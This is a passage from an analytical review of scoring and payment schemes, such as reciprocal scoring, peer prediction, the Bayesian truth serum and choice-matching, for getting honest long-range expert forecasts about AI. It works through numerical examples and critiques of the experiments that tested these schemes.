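The result would matter for AI, where a sponsor wants to know about the early and late ends of a range as well as its middle, but the measure is poorly suited to ranges. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five figures, so forecasters do better on average by giving figures that are close together, however uncertain they are. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster whose figures for a day's temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, when the outcome is 75. Her penalty is 1,125. If she had answered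 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, claiming a certainty she did not have, it would have been 135.

The Brier group gave narrower ranges than the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ranges on the other two, measured by the distance between each group's median lowest and median highest figures. Some of the Brier group's advantage may therefore come from a flaw in the measure. Reciprocal scoring does not have this flaw, because it compares a forecaster's high figure with the panel's high figure and her low figure with the panel's low figure.

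### Why the paid groups did better

The two paid groups worked about equally hard. The reciprocal group's median time was slightly longer and its median number of sources slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both paid groups spent a few minutes more on the whole survey than the control group did, or less than a minute more per question.

Five prizes of $100 among 428 people average about $1.17 per person, so money alone probably doesn't explain the extra work. Karger and colleagues also told both paid groups that the study was looking for new superforecasters and that the five winners could take part in future competitions. They asked the control group to answer as if a friend had wanted their opinion. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of payment with the effects of recognition and of being told that accuracy matters. A sponsor paying a flat fee could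 also offer recognition and tell forecasters that accuracy matters, at almost no extra cost.

Paying only the top five also changes the incentives. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that proper scoring rules reward honesty when every forecaster is paid according to her score, but not when forecasters compete for a single prize. Five prizes among more than 400 people create much the same problem. If nearly everyone expects oil to cost 72 dollars, a participant who agrees will get a decent score but probably no money. Answering 80 makes a bad score more likely, but it also improves her chance of finishing in the top five. Lehmann considers this a mostly theoretical worry in such studies, because participants rarely understand the rules well enough to exploit them. Professional forecasters might understand them well enough.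 The experiment therefore compares two competitions for a few prizes, neither of which gave people the exact incentives the theory describes.

### A reference panel paid for accuracy

The design differs from the two-team scheme that Karger and colleagues recommend. They report that the superforecasters competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, although the instructions for participants describe the superforecasters as being scored against each other. Prizes based on outcomes gave the panel its own reason to get the answers right, and it had nothing to gain from guessing what the online participants would say. A sponsor asking about AI in 2040 cannot wait for the outcome before paying. If it scores two teams against each other instead, the panel's pay depends on the other team's forecasts.

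Lehmann notes that this makes the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring. The participants may well have thought that the superforecasters' answers were much nearer the truth than their own, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than a panel no better than themselves. Karger and colleagues encouraged this belief by telling the reciprocal group that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

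The participants who were paid to match the panel seem to have taken that advice and just made forecasts, as the scheme intends. Their median was further from the superforecasters' median than the Brier group's was on seven of the ten questions, and it should have been closer if they had been good at guessing the panel's particular views. For new cases in India, the panel's median was about 75,000, the Brier group's was 118,000 and the reciprocal group's was 122,000. But these participants had no way of knowing what the panel thought, whereas AI experts often know their colleagues' views quite well from reading their papers and arguing with them at conferences.

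The participants also had little private evidence to withhold. For each question, they were given a link to historical data and told to spend up to five minutes on it. Theory predicts a loss when an expert knows something her peers do not, as Maya does about her company's internal trial, but that loss could hardly appear in such a study. Lehmann also raises this gap and asks whether skilled forecasters would be better at colluding.

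Finally, participants had good reason to trust the superforecasters' predictions of oil prices three weeks ahead, because the superforecasters had earned their records on questions of that kind. An AI expert has less reason to trust a panel's forecasts of AI capabilities in 2040.

### Two teams judge COVID-19 policies

The 2020 study is closer to how a sponsor would use reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises. Over two weeks, the forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and in 2021. They then repeated the estimates for each of 13 measures (eleven single policies and two bundles), assuming the government adopted it immediately. The difference from the first estimate was the measure's expected effect.

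The forecasters worked alone for the first four days. After that they could message teammates and see their own team's median. Here the organizers did score the two teams against each other, paying each forecaster a bonus based on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was lower for their estimates of the low and high ends of the range, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th. The forecasters thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save no lives that year.

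Karger and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the method gives stable estimates. It does suggest that a third team of similar people would have produced a similar ranking. But the two teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and each was paid to predict what the other would conclude. Some of the ranking also follows from logic, since a bundle should save more lives than any one of its parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people should save more than one on gatherings of more than fifty. The study had no comparison group paid a flat fee, and such a group might have agreed just as well. Lehmann concludes that the study only shows how to run the scheme.

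### Agreement without accuracy

Two of the forecasts could be checked, because the first estimates were of what would happen without any of the measures, and the government adopted none of them in the form described. In early August 2020, the median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths. The country reported just under 379,000. Karger and colleagues put this close to the 75th percentile of the forecasts, but their table gives the 75th percentile as 333,000 and the 95th as 450,000, so the outcome was further from the median than they say. It was still within the range the forecasters considered plausible, and good forecasters will sometimes be this far off.

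The forecast for 2021 was worse, with a median of about 110,000 deaths and only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By September 29 the country had reported just under 317,000. Both forecasts were too low, but they concern one pandemic and came from one group of forecasters, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated misses would be.

The bonuses did not reflect these misses, because they do not penalize errors that forecasters share. A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have lost money, because that number was nearly 100,000 away from the typical answer.

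The policy ranking may still have been right despite the misses. A policy that prevents a tenth of all deaths would save 28,000 people out of 280,000 or about 38,000 out of 379,000, and it might rank the same in both cases. But a sponsor relying on the lower figure would underestimate how much the policy was worth. Similarly, a panel that underestimates how fast AI systems will improve might rank safety measures sensibly and still advise a government that none of them is worth its cost.

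Karger and colleagues could check the ranking only against later research on similar measures. A 2021 study of 114 areas in Europe by Sharma and colleagues found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than fifty people second from last. But the forecasters also expected a stay-at-home order to do more than any other single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most of the orders those studies examined. This is reasonable, but the same differences in definition also weaken the comparisons that favored the forecasters.

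### Forecasters who did not report their beliefs

After the tournament, Karger and colleagues asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they always had, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else.

The reasons they gave were mostly the ones theory predicts. Seven forecasters had treated their own team's median, even if inaccurate, as a good guide to the other team's. Five thought they could spot patterns in how the others would respond, and four thought the other team might be biased in a particular direction. Three believed they had found information that the other team lacked, and these are the people a sponsor would most want to hear from.

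Karger and colleagues call the distortion minimal because the seven put the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15%. Whether that is small depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the death toll, 15% of 280,000 is 42,000 deaths, more than the forecasters expected any single policy to prevent. The reported policy effects would still be roughly right if a forecaster shifted all her estimates in the same direction, but not if she shifted only some of them.

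The forecasters had strong records and had agreed to take part in a study of honest forecasting, but more than a third of those who answered still sometimes moved their reports away from what they believed. People with a stake in AI policy may do so more often. Showing forecasters their own team's median probably made the problem worse, because it gave them an easy number to copy. An organizer could hide the median until the final forecasts are in, but this would prevent some useful discussion.

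### Small probabilities

Many of the most important AI questions concern unlikely events, such as a catastrophe with a chance of 1% or less. Outcomes are little help in judging such forecasts. If the true chance of an accident this year is 5% and a panel forecasts 1%, the year will most likely pass without an accident, and the panel's forecast will seem accurate.

*Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of rewarding such forecasts. Lehmann reports that proxy scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than simply asking people, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This suggests that the benefit of peer-based payment extends to unlikely events.

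However, matching the Brier score is a fairly low standard here, because that score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Such weak incentives can hardly explain better answers by themselves. People may also take more care when they know that someone will score them, and Lehmann lists this accountability effect among the explanations that future experiments should separate from the effect of payment.

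The result also cannot show whether a panel's forecast of an unprecedented event is accurate. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions for which they have some standard of truth, and none exists for the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe.

Atanasov and colleagues also found that question format matters. In one format, which they call a menu, people answer a list of yes-or-no questions instead of typing a number. Lehmann notes that the menu took respondents twice as long as other formats, such as text boxes, and that more of them dropped out over the survey period. This is a strong argument for letting busy experts type a number when they have many questions to answer.

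### Film revenues

An older experiment, published by Court and colleagues in 2018, gave less favorable results. In it, 167 people forecast how much films would take in at the Australian box office on their opening weekend. In one part, called "Guess of Guesses", participants earned more the closer their forecasts were to the median forecast. There was no separate panel of better forecasters, so participants had less reason to expect the median to be close to the truth.

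Lehmann reports that the participants' forecasts were better than random guesses. The same people did much better on a different set of questions, for which the researchers compared their answers directly with the outcomes. This could be because matching other people is a weaker incentive than matching reality, but the second set of questions may also have been easier. Lehmann also finds it unclear how far the participants knew that their pay depended on how close they were to the median, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't know about. Karger and colleagues criticize the study for lacking a control group. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether paying people to match the median made their forecasts better or worse than a flat fee would have.

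## Scoring answers against what experts expect of one another

A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. If eBay paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would do best to hide the bad experience. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives this example and proposes a different payment, peer prediction, which turns each person's answer into a forecast of what someone else will say and pays for its accuracy. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, asks people for the forecast directly. Under either scheme, an answer that few others give can still pay best. Miller and colleagues write mostly about product reviews, but they also mention outcomes too far in the future to motivate anyone now.

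### How peer prediction works

Suppose a sponsor asks a panel whether AI systems will be able to run a long research project alone "soon" or "late". Before anyone looks at private evidence, the two are equally likely. Each expert's evidence then points the right way 70% of the time. An expert whose evidence points to "soon" believes "soon" with 70% confidence, so the chance that a randomly chosen colleague will also report "soon" is, in her view,

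$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58.$$

An expert whose evidence points to "late" puts that chance at 0.42.

The experts report only "soon" or "late". The sponsor converts a report of "soon" into a 58% forecast that the colleague will say "soon", and a report of "late" into a 42% forecast of the same event, then scores the forecast against what the colleague says. Under squared error, an expert with "soon" evidence expects a penalty of 0.244 if she reports "soon" and 0.269 if she reports "late". With the 500-dollar prize used earlier, she expects to earn about 13 dollars more by reporting honestly, provided that the colleague is honest too.

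In this balanced case, paying for simple agreement would work equally well, because each expert thinks her colleague will probably share her evidence. The two schemes create different incentives when everyone expects the same answer. Miller and colleagues describe a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of raters and a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed rater still thinks the next rater has a 54% chance of being pleased, so under simple agreement she would claim to be pleased. Peer prediction treats a report of "pleased" as a 71% forecast that the next rater will be pleased, and a report of "disappointed" as a 54% forecast. She believes the chance is 54%, so she does best by reporting her disappointment.

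### What the sponsor has to know

To convert answers into forecasts, the sponsor must know the experts' common prior and how reliable their evidence is. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past reviews. A film website has many of these, but a sponsor asking about AI in 2040 would have to guess both the prior and the reliability.

If the sponsor misjudges what the experts believed at the start, they can lose the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the sponsor assumes even odds, but published charts have already convinced the whole panel that "soon" is 80% likely. An expert whose own evidence points to "late" still thinks "soon" is 63% likely, and sees a 55% chance that a colleague will report it. Under the sponsor's formula, her answer is scored as a forecast of the colleague's report: 58% for "soon" if she reports "soon", and 42% if she reports "late". The first is closer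 to 55%, so she reports "soon", and so does everyone else, whatever they have found. In this example, any shared starting belief above 70% has the same effect. If the sponsor knows about the 80%, it can use forecasts of 66% and 55% instead. Honest reporting then earns more again, but only by about six dollars.

The example also shows that the scheme requires experts to report their evidence, not their opinion. The expert with "late" evidence thinks "soon" is more likely, so if the sponsor asks what she expects, her honest answer is "soon". With the right prior, though, the scheme pays her more for "late". The distinction hardly matters in a product review, where raters report their own experience. In a forecasting panel, the sponsor would have to ask which way each expert's private evidence points, and each expert would have to separate that evidence from everything she has read.

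Miller and colleagues show that the sponsor can motivate effort by multiplying all the payments by the same number, which doesn't change which report is best for the expert but can be expensive. In the first example, finding evidence raises an expert's expected payment by only 6.40 dollars. If the research costs her 1,000 dollars, the sponsor would have to pay her 12,500 dollars whenever her report matches her colleague's, or 7,250 dollars on average, to make it worthwhile without ever charging her money. A 5,000-dollar prize for being right about the event itself would be enough, and would cost 3,500 dollars on average. Paying for matches costs about twice as much because a colleague's report is sometimes wrong about the event.

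Experts can also answer in turn, each scored against the next, so that later experts can build on earlier answers. The last expert then has nobody to be scored against and no reason to be careful. This weakens the incentive for the expert before her, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the last three answers secret until all three are in, then scoring those experts against each other in a ring.

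### Empty agreement

Experts can earn more by all giving the same answer than by all answering honestly. If everyone in the first example always says "soon", the sponsor forecasts a 58% chance that each colleague will say "soon", and the colleague always does. The penalty is $(1-0.58)^2$, or 0.176, compared with 0.244 when everyone is honest. Each expert receives 412 dollars instead of 378 without doing any research, and would lose money by being the only one to say "late".

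Miller and colleagues thought people would probably settle on honesty anyway, because they cannot easily communicate or because they dislike lying. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with nearly 2,000 online workers in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Groups of three or four played children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be either of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave gummy bears. Each player privately received a candy and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid the players by comparing their claims. Each game lasted 20 or 30 rounds.

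In the first version, honest players would have earned an average of 91 cents a round, while players who all claimed M&M's earned $1.50. By the end, about 46% of groups had settled on claiming M&M's and about 5% on honesty. The second version paid the same for agreeing on either candy, so many players went by the odds instead. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55%, and 36% of groups settled on claiming them, compared with under 4% on honesty. Experts on an AI panel could similarly settle on answers that match the published charts, and those who know each other's work might not need twenty rounds to do so.

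Gao and colleagues then tried to remove the incentive for all four players to claim the same candy. One version made identical claims unprofitable, and another paid only 15 cents for them, compared with an expected 50 cents for honesty. Players mostly stopped making identical claims, but no group settled on honesty. When players instead received a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds told the truth in every round.

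*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that such failures may occur partly because the scheme has several equilibria. The last two versions show that making the untruthful equilibria less attractive does not guarantee honesty. Their payment rules were harder to follow, and more than half the players in one version answered almost at random.

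The comparison with flat payment has a weakness beyond the ones Lehmann raises. The flat-fee players played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so some of the difference may come from playing in a group. The instructions were also written to present a false claim as acceptable. Experts who give a sponsor their professional opinion would probably feel less free to make it up, though some of them would understand the payments better than the workers did.

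Two other tests are closer to forecasting. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) used an experimental platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, where people trade bets on events. They report that the two can perform similarly, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether peer prediction beats a flat fee. Mandal and colleagues (2020) set out to study long-term forecasting, but Lehmann finds their evidence unconvincing. Participants in every group did worse than random guessing, and the claim about long-run accuracy rested on people staying more engaged under a scheme that mixed peer prediction with payment for accuracy.

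### Scoring many questions together

Later designs use several questions at once to avoid rewarding uninformative agreement. They pay two experts based on how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often their answers match across different questions. In the first example, two honest experts agree 58% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on unrelated questions, so they earn 8% of the prize. Two experts who say "soon" to everything agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Lehmann traces the idea to a 2013 scheme for yes-or-no questions and describes a 2016 extension to questions with more than two possible answers.

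AI questions are a poor fit for this scoring because many depend on how fast the technology improves overall. In the extreme case where one underlying fact settles every question, honest experts also agree across questions 58% of the time, and their reward disappears.

The designs can also fail if experts have something easier to agree on than the truth, a limitation that *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of students grading essays. In their model, a grader judges an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing 90% of the time and its length always. Two graders who assess quality will agree only 58% of the time, while two who check the writing will agree 82% of the time. Two who check the length, which is the easiest and least useful assessment, will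 always agree. Experts on an AI panel could similarly agree with little effort by reading a date off a published chart.

Knowing more can also put an expert at a disadvantage, as it did the player who recognized the woodcock. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking each expert for her own answer and for the answer less informed people would give. They assume that people with more expertise know what people with less would answer, and they design payments that reward the deeper information more. The assumption fits Maya, who has seen the internal trial and can easily say what someone with only the charts would predict. But the sponsor must know how to rank the levels of expertise, or learn the ranking from many tasks. For forecasts about AI in 2040, it is unclear whether company researchers, economists or superforecasters should rank highest.

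### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's scheme relieves the sponsor of having to know the prior. Each panel member chooses an answer from a fixed list and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. She receives two scores. The information score for answer $k$ is

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of the panel that chose $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares that members predicted for it. (The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product.) The score is positive if the answer proves more common than the panel predicted. The prediction score is

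$$\sum_k \bar x_k\log\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k},$$

where $y_k$ is the member's own prediction. It is zero if she predicted the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose the question is whether AI systems will do most AI research without human help by 2040. Forty percent of the panel answer yes, and every member had predicted that 30% would. A yes scores $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or about 0.29, and a no scores $\log(0.6/0.7)$, or about −0.15. The slightly wrong prediction lowers everyone's score by 0.02. A member who had predicted only 10% would have lost 0.31 instead. If the answer and prediction scores count equally, the panel's total is always zero, so the scheme moves money from some members to others. The sponsor can add a fixed fee to keep everyone's payment positive.

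An honest answer scores well because an expert's own evidence makes her think that such evidence is common, while colleagues without it have no reason to think so. She therefore expects her answer to be more common than the panel predicts. Suppose the earlier expert, whose evidence points to "late", is on a panel that started out 80% confident in "soon". If the panel is large and honest, her expected information score is 0.07 for "late" and −0.17 for "soon". The sponsor doesn't need to know the 80% figure, because the members' predictions reflect it. As with peer prediction, "late" is her honest answer only if the question is about her evidence, because she still thinks "soon" is more likely.

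Dissenters also fare better under the serum than under a payment for closeness. If 10% of a panel give a late date and members predicted 5%, each dissenter gets an information score of 0.69, the highest on the panel unless another answer was even more surprisingly common. If members predicted 15%, each gets −0.41. But a surprisingly common answer can still be wrong. Suppose a company privately shows an impressive but misleading demonstration to many experts, each of whom thinks few others have seen it. More experts will then answer yes than the panel predicted, and the serum will reward their mistake. Prelec's later "surprisingly popular" rule for choosing a group's answer uses the same comparison of actual and predicted shares.

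The Bayesian truth serum also has equilibria in which the answers carry no information. If every expert answers yes and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero. An honest panel's scores also average zero when the two parts of the score count equally, but its members have to do the research. Lehmann reports that experts earn at least as much in such equilibria as they do when everyone is honest.

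### What the proof assumes

Prelec's proof requires a common prior, a large panel and fixed answer categories. It also assumes that people with the same evidence reach the same belief. If so, panel members who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann notes that the serum's data make it easy to check whether the panel shares a prior, but that no study has reported doing so.

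Members of an AI panel may disagree about how credulous their colleagues are. Suppose that, on the earlier panel where 40% answered yes, half the members think the field is prone to hype and predict 60% yes, while the other half still predict 30%. A yes now earns −0.06 and a no earns 0.13, even though nobody has changed their answer. The money goes to those who answered no instead of those who answered yes because some members misjudged their colleagues.

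The panel must be large, because on a small panel one prediction can change everyone's pay. On a panel of 20, a member who predicts that 1% of the panel will answer yes, instead of 30%, raises the score of every yes answer by 0.17. If she predicts 0%, the geometric mean of the predictions is zero and every yes answer would get an infinite score, so the sponsor has to forbid zeros. A panel of AI experts with detailed knowledge of one question could easily be smaller than 20. Fixed answer categories are also restrictive, because a sponsor usually wants a probability or a date.

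Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one or two at a time, as Lehmann describes.

| Version | What it no longer needs | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small-panel serum (2012) | A large panel; three people are enough | Yes-or-no answers, though a 2013 version allows more categories |
| Divergence-based serum (2014) | A large panel or a common prior | Predictions consistent with people's own answers |
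| Peer truth serum (2016) | A common prior, or the same belief from the same evidence | Several questions per person |

Lehmann finds that such improvements usually complicate the schemes. Choice-matching, which adds a question whose answer the sponsor can check, is an attempt to make the Bayesian truth serum easier to explain.

### Tests of the truth serum

MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts. The best evidence on whether the serum's payments make people more honest comes from five experiments that Weaver and Prelec published in 2013, which Lehmann describes in some detail. In most of them, people said which names on a list they recognized, some of them made up. People paid according to the serum claimed to recognize fewer names and were better at spotting the made-up ones than people paid a flat fee. This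 held even when the researchers paid people a little extra for every name they claimed to know.

In the fifth experiment, people who were giving away real earnings donated 44% of them. People who were only asked what they would donate said 77%. A third group answered the same hypothetical question under the Bayesian truth serum and said 47%.

In most of these experiments, however, the researchers told people that they would earn most by answering truthfully, without explaining the serum. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it works as long as people believe the claim, whether or not the serum is used to score them. Only the third experiment left the claim out. Participants there saw just their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. A panel forecasting AI would have much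 less chance to learn this way, because its members would answer fewer questions and could not be scored until their colleagues had answered too.

Frank and colleagues (2017) found less evidence of such learning. They asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid extra for heads and high numbers. One group read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers. A second group read the same statement and also saw live scores. The statement reduced cheating, but showing the scores added little to this effect.

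Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on giving money to a public good. About 40% voted yes when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling people that the serum rewarded honesty brought the hypothetical figure down to 66%. Warning them that people tend to overstate their generosity worked just as well, and a sponsor paying a flat fee can give a warning too. The serum's effect appeared only among women and inexperienced participants, which suggests it might do less for a panel of experienced experts. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from splitting one student sample into smaller groups.

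These studies mostly concern facts about the respondents themselves, which they can report without research. There is less evidence on forecasts. Lee and colleagues (2018) used the serum for predictions of American football games, and even the participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts. Their study does not show whether the serum would motivate a specialist to spend a day researching what AI will be like in 2040.

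### Long-run energy prices

Zhou and colleagues (2019) came closer to that use. They asked experts how energy prices would change over the long run, gave them seven ranges to choose from, and scored the answers with the serum. Lehmann points out that the scores jump between neighboring answers. For the price of oil in Australia, experts who predicted a rise of 11% to 25%, or of 51% or more, would have received high positive scores, but those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% would have received negative scores.

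This cannot be a sensible measure of accuracy, since a forecast in the middle cannot be worse than both a lower and a higher one. Lehmann concludes that the serum's assumptions failed. They may well have, but a small number of experts could also produce such jumps, because the formula treats the ranges as unrelated labels. Suppose a panel has 20 experts, and five, two and four of them choose three neighboring ranges, for which members had predicted shares of 15%, 20% and 12%. The scores are 0.51, −0.69 and 0.51. If two experts move from the first range to the middle one, the scores become zero, zero and 0.51. A panel asked to choose between periods such as 2031–2035 and 2036–2040 would face the same problem, and an expert whose honest answer fell in a low-scoring period would lose money to colleagues who chose the periods just before and after it.

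The study provides little evidence about accuracy. The ranges were wide, and the outermost ones were open-ended. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the short-term forecasts had come true but gave no measure of error and no benchmark. Before asking for forecasts, they also showed the experts three videos of possible futures, which may have influenced the answers.

### Telling people that honesty pays

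Most researchers avoid explaining the schemes because few participants would follow the explanation. Lehmann quotes a 2021 review by Charness and colleagues that calls the schemes "extraordinarily difficult to fathom", and argues that payments people do not understand cannot affect what they do. Gao and colleagues reduced the payments to a small table and quizzed players on the rules, but many players then used their understanding to coordinate on false claims.

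In two studies of the peer truth serum, researchers explained only its basic features, in one to students grading each other's work and in the other to online workers reporting on themselves. Both studies found small but significant improvements in data quality. Lehmann doubts that the participants understood the scheme itself, so even here the payments may not have caused the improvements.

If the assurance accounts for most of the effect, a sponsor might give it and skip the mathematics. Lehmann objects that it may be untrue. Honesty earns the most, on average, only if the others are honest and the assumptions hold, which nobody can guarantee in advance. He cites the energy price study as a case in which honest answers would not have earned the most. In a 2012 survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, John and colleagues told participants that the serum rewards truthful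 answers, and admissions rose slightly. Yet the researchers plainly expected some participants to lie, because they also asked how many of the guilty would admit their guilt.

Participants who find out that such a claim was false may stop trusting researchers' instructions, and Lehmann thinks the ethics need more attention. An AI panel would be a bad place to take this risk, because its members could look up the scheme and the sponsor would want them back the following year. The sponsor could instead say, truthfully, that honesty pays best if the others are honest and certain assumptions hold. It is unclear whether this would work as well, because each expert may then wonder what her colleagues will do.

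## Linking distant questions to ones that resolve soon

A purely peer-based payment depends only on the experts' reports, so a panel that agrees on a mistake loses nothing. A sponsor can tie part of the pay to facts long before 2040 by asking the same experts to forecast next year's AI developments as well, and paying them partly on those outcomes. Several schemes work this way, and each relies on a link between the near outcome and the distant answer. If that link is weak, the sponsor pays for good forecasts of next year but learns little about 2040.

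### Choice-matching

*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) starts with a multiple-choice question whose answer nobody can check. Each respondent also does a second task that the sponsor can score. Her pay depends partly on her own score and partly on the average score of the other people who picked the same answer. In the main version, the second task is to predict how the other respondents will answer, but a forecast of an event that resolves soon can replace that prediction.

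Suppose the distant question is whether AI systems will do most AI research without human help by 2035, and the near one is whether any model will pass 80% on a named new benchmark by the end of next year. If $S$ is an expert's own score on the near question and $\bar S$ is the average score of the others who gave her answer about 2035, she receives

$$\lambda S+(1-\lambda)\bar S,$$

where the sponsor chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Say it chooses a half and uses the 500-dollar Brier prize. Experts who expect automated research by 2035 give the benchmark result a 70% chance, and those who don't give it 40%.

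Maya is in the first group. If she answers yes about 2035, she gets the same score as people whose short-term forecasts match hers, and she expects their penalty to be 0.21. If she answers no, she gets the same score as people who said 40%, and she expects their penalty to be 0.30. She therefore expects to earn $22.50 more by answering honestly about 2035, and she gets the money at the end of next year.

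The sponsor pays an expert only if the other experts, between them, chose every possible answer. This rule removes the incentive for everyone to give the same answer, which was a problem with peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum. It also limits the question to a few options, because the panel needs at least two more members than there are answers, and nobody is paid if an unpopular answer such as "never" goes unchosen.

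The payment rewards experts for joining the group whose near-term forecasts they trust most, which is not always the group they agree with about 2035. An expert might see a 70% chance that AI will beat the benchmark but think that real research is so much untidier than any test that automating it will take decades. His honest answer about 2035 is no. The other people who say no put the chance of beating the benchmark at 40%, so he earns $22.50 more by saying yes. His views are consistent with each other, and a sponsor would want to know about them.

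The spread of forecasts within each group also matters, because $\bar S$ is the average of the members' scores, not the score of their average forecast. If half of the yes group say 50% and half say 90%, their average matches Maya's own 70%, but each of them is 20 points away from her. If everyone in the no group says 55%, they are only 15 points away, so she does better by joining them. Cvitanić and colleagues show that their main version tolerates some disagreement, as long as people who give the same answer are closer to each other than to the rest.

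They also warn that people may falsely claim to belong to a group with a reputation for knowledge. In a survey that asks people's occupations and scores them on predicting everyone's occupations, a respondent might claim to be a labor economist to share the labor economists' score. On an AI panel, if most of the people who expect early automation work at AI companies and know what those companies will release next year, a skeptic has the same reason to claim to expect it too. An expert also earns nothing for research that changes her mind about 2035 but not her benchmark forecast.

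### A test with solar panels

Researchers have used choice-matching in several kinds of survey, including one on investors' beliefs about how ethical funds perform. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, examined whether people believe in the link the method depends on. In early 2021 they asked 195 people in Warsaw for the most they would pay each year in extra tax for solar panels in the city's public spaces. Earlier in the survey, the same people had divided 1,000 zloty (about 220 euros) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. For a few people chosen at random, the researchers paid out the money as divided.

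About half the participants also learned that for some of those drawn, the researchers would use the average division chosen by people who gave similar answers about solar panels. Someone who exaggerated her enthusiasm for solar power might then give more to the forest than she wanted. This group named an average of 300 zloty for the panels, compared with 198 in the group without the incentive.

Nobody knows what the participants would really have paid, so the higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. People usually overstate what they would pay in surveys about imaginary payments, and one might have expected an honesty incentive to lower the amounts. Zawojska and Krawczyk reply that people may also understate their support when they can name any amount, and cite an earlier study that found the same pattern as theirs.

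The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.145 between people's rankings on the two questions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Zawojska and Krawczyk then described the two questions to another 166 people and offered a prize for guessing how the answers were related. Of those who read a short description of the payment, 54% correctly guessed that people who gave more to the forest also offered more for solar panels, compared with 50% of those who read the full description. A quarter or slightly more guessed the opposite, and the rest expected no relationship.

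A participant who expects no relationship has no financial reason to be honest, and one who expects the wrong relationship may have a reason to lie. For instance, she might like both causes but think that generous forest donors care little for solar power. So the scheme probably gave a large part of the sample no useful incentive. Zawojska and Krawczyk advise researchers to test beliefs about the link before the main study, which an AI sponsor could do cheaply with a pilot group. AI experts would know more about how their colleagues' views fit together than these participants did about strangers' donations. That would strengthen the incentive for experts whose views follow the usual pattern, but make it more harmful for the rest.

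### Scoring settled and open questions together

When a sponsor has a long list of questions, some will resolve early. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), a well-funded tournament can recruit thousands of forecasters, ask them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. A sponsor with a few dozen AI specialists and a list of questions about the 2030s can't do this, and if it judges people only on the few questions that have resolved, it may pick the wrong forecasters.

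A question of the form "Will this happen by the end of 2036?" can resolve early only if the event happens, so early scores favor forecasters who give higher probabilities. Suppose Ruth gives 60% to each of ten such questions and Tom gives 20%, and two of the events have happened by 2028. On those two, Ruth's average squared error is 0.16 and Tom's is 0.64. If none of the other eight events happens by the deadline, Tom will finish with an average of 0.16 and Ruth with 0.32.

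*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) proposes full accuracy scoring, which scores settled questions against their outcomes and open ones against a proxy, as in proxy scoring. If in 2028 the panel gives each of the eight remaining events a 20% chance, Ruth's average penalty over all ten questions is 0.16 and Tom's is 0.13, and the sponsor ranks them correctly eight years early.

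But that ranking depends on the panel's forecasts. If the panel had given the remaining events a 30% chance, Ruth would have come out ahead, with 0.10 against Tom's 0.14. The earlier test by Witkowski and colleagues gives some reason to trust proxy scores for identifying good forecasters, but their questions were all due within ten months. On a list that runs to 2040, nearly every question stays open for years, and during that time full accuracy scoring relies mostly on proxy scores, with only a few real outcomes.

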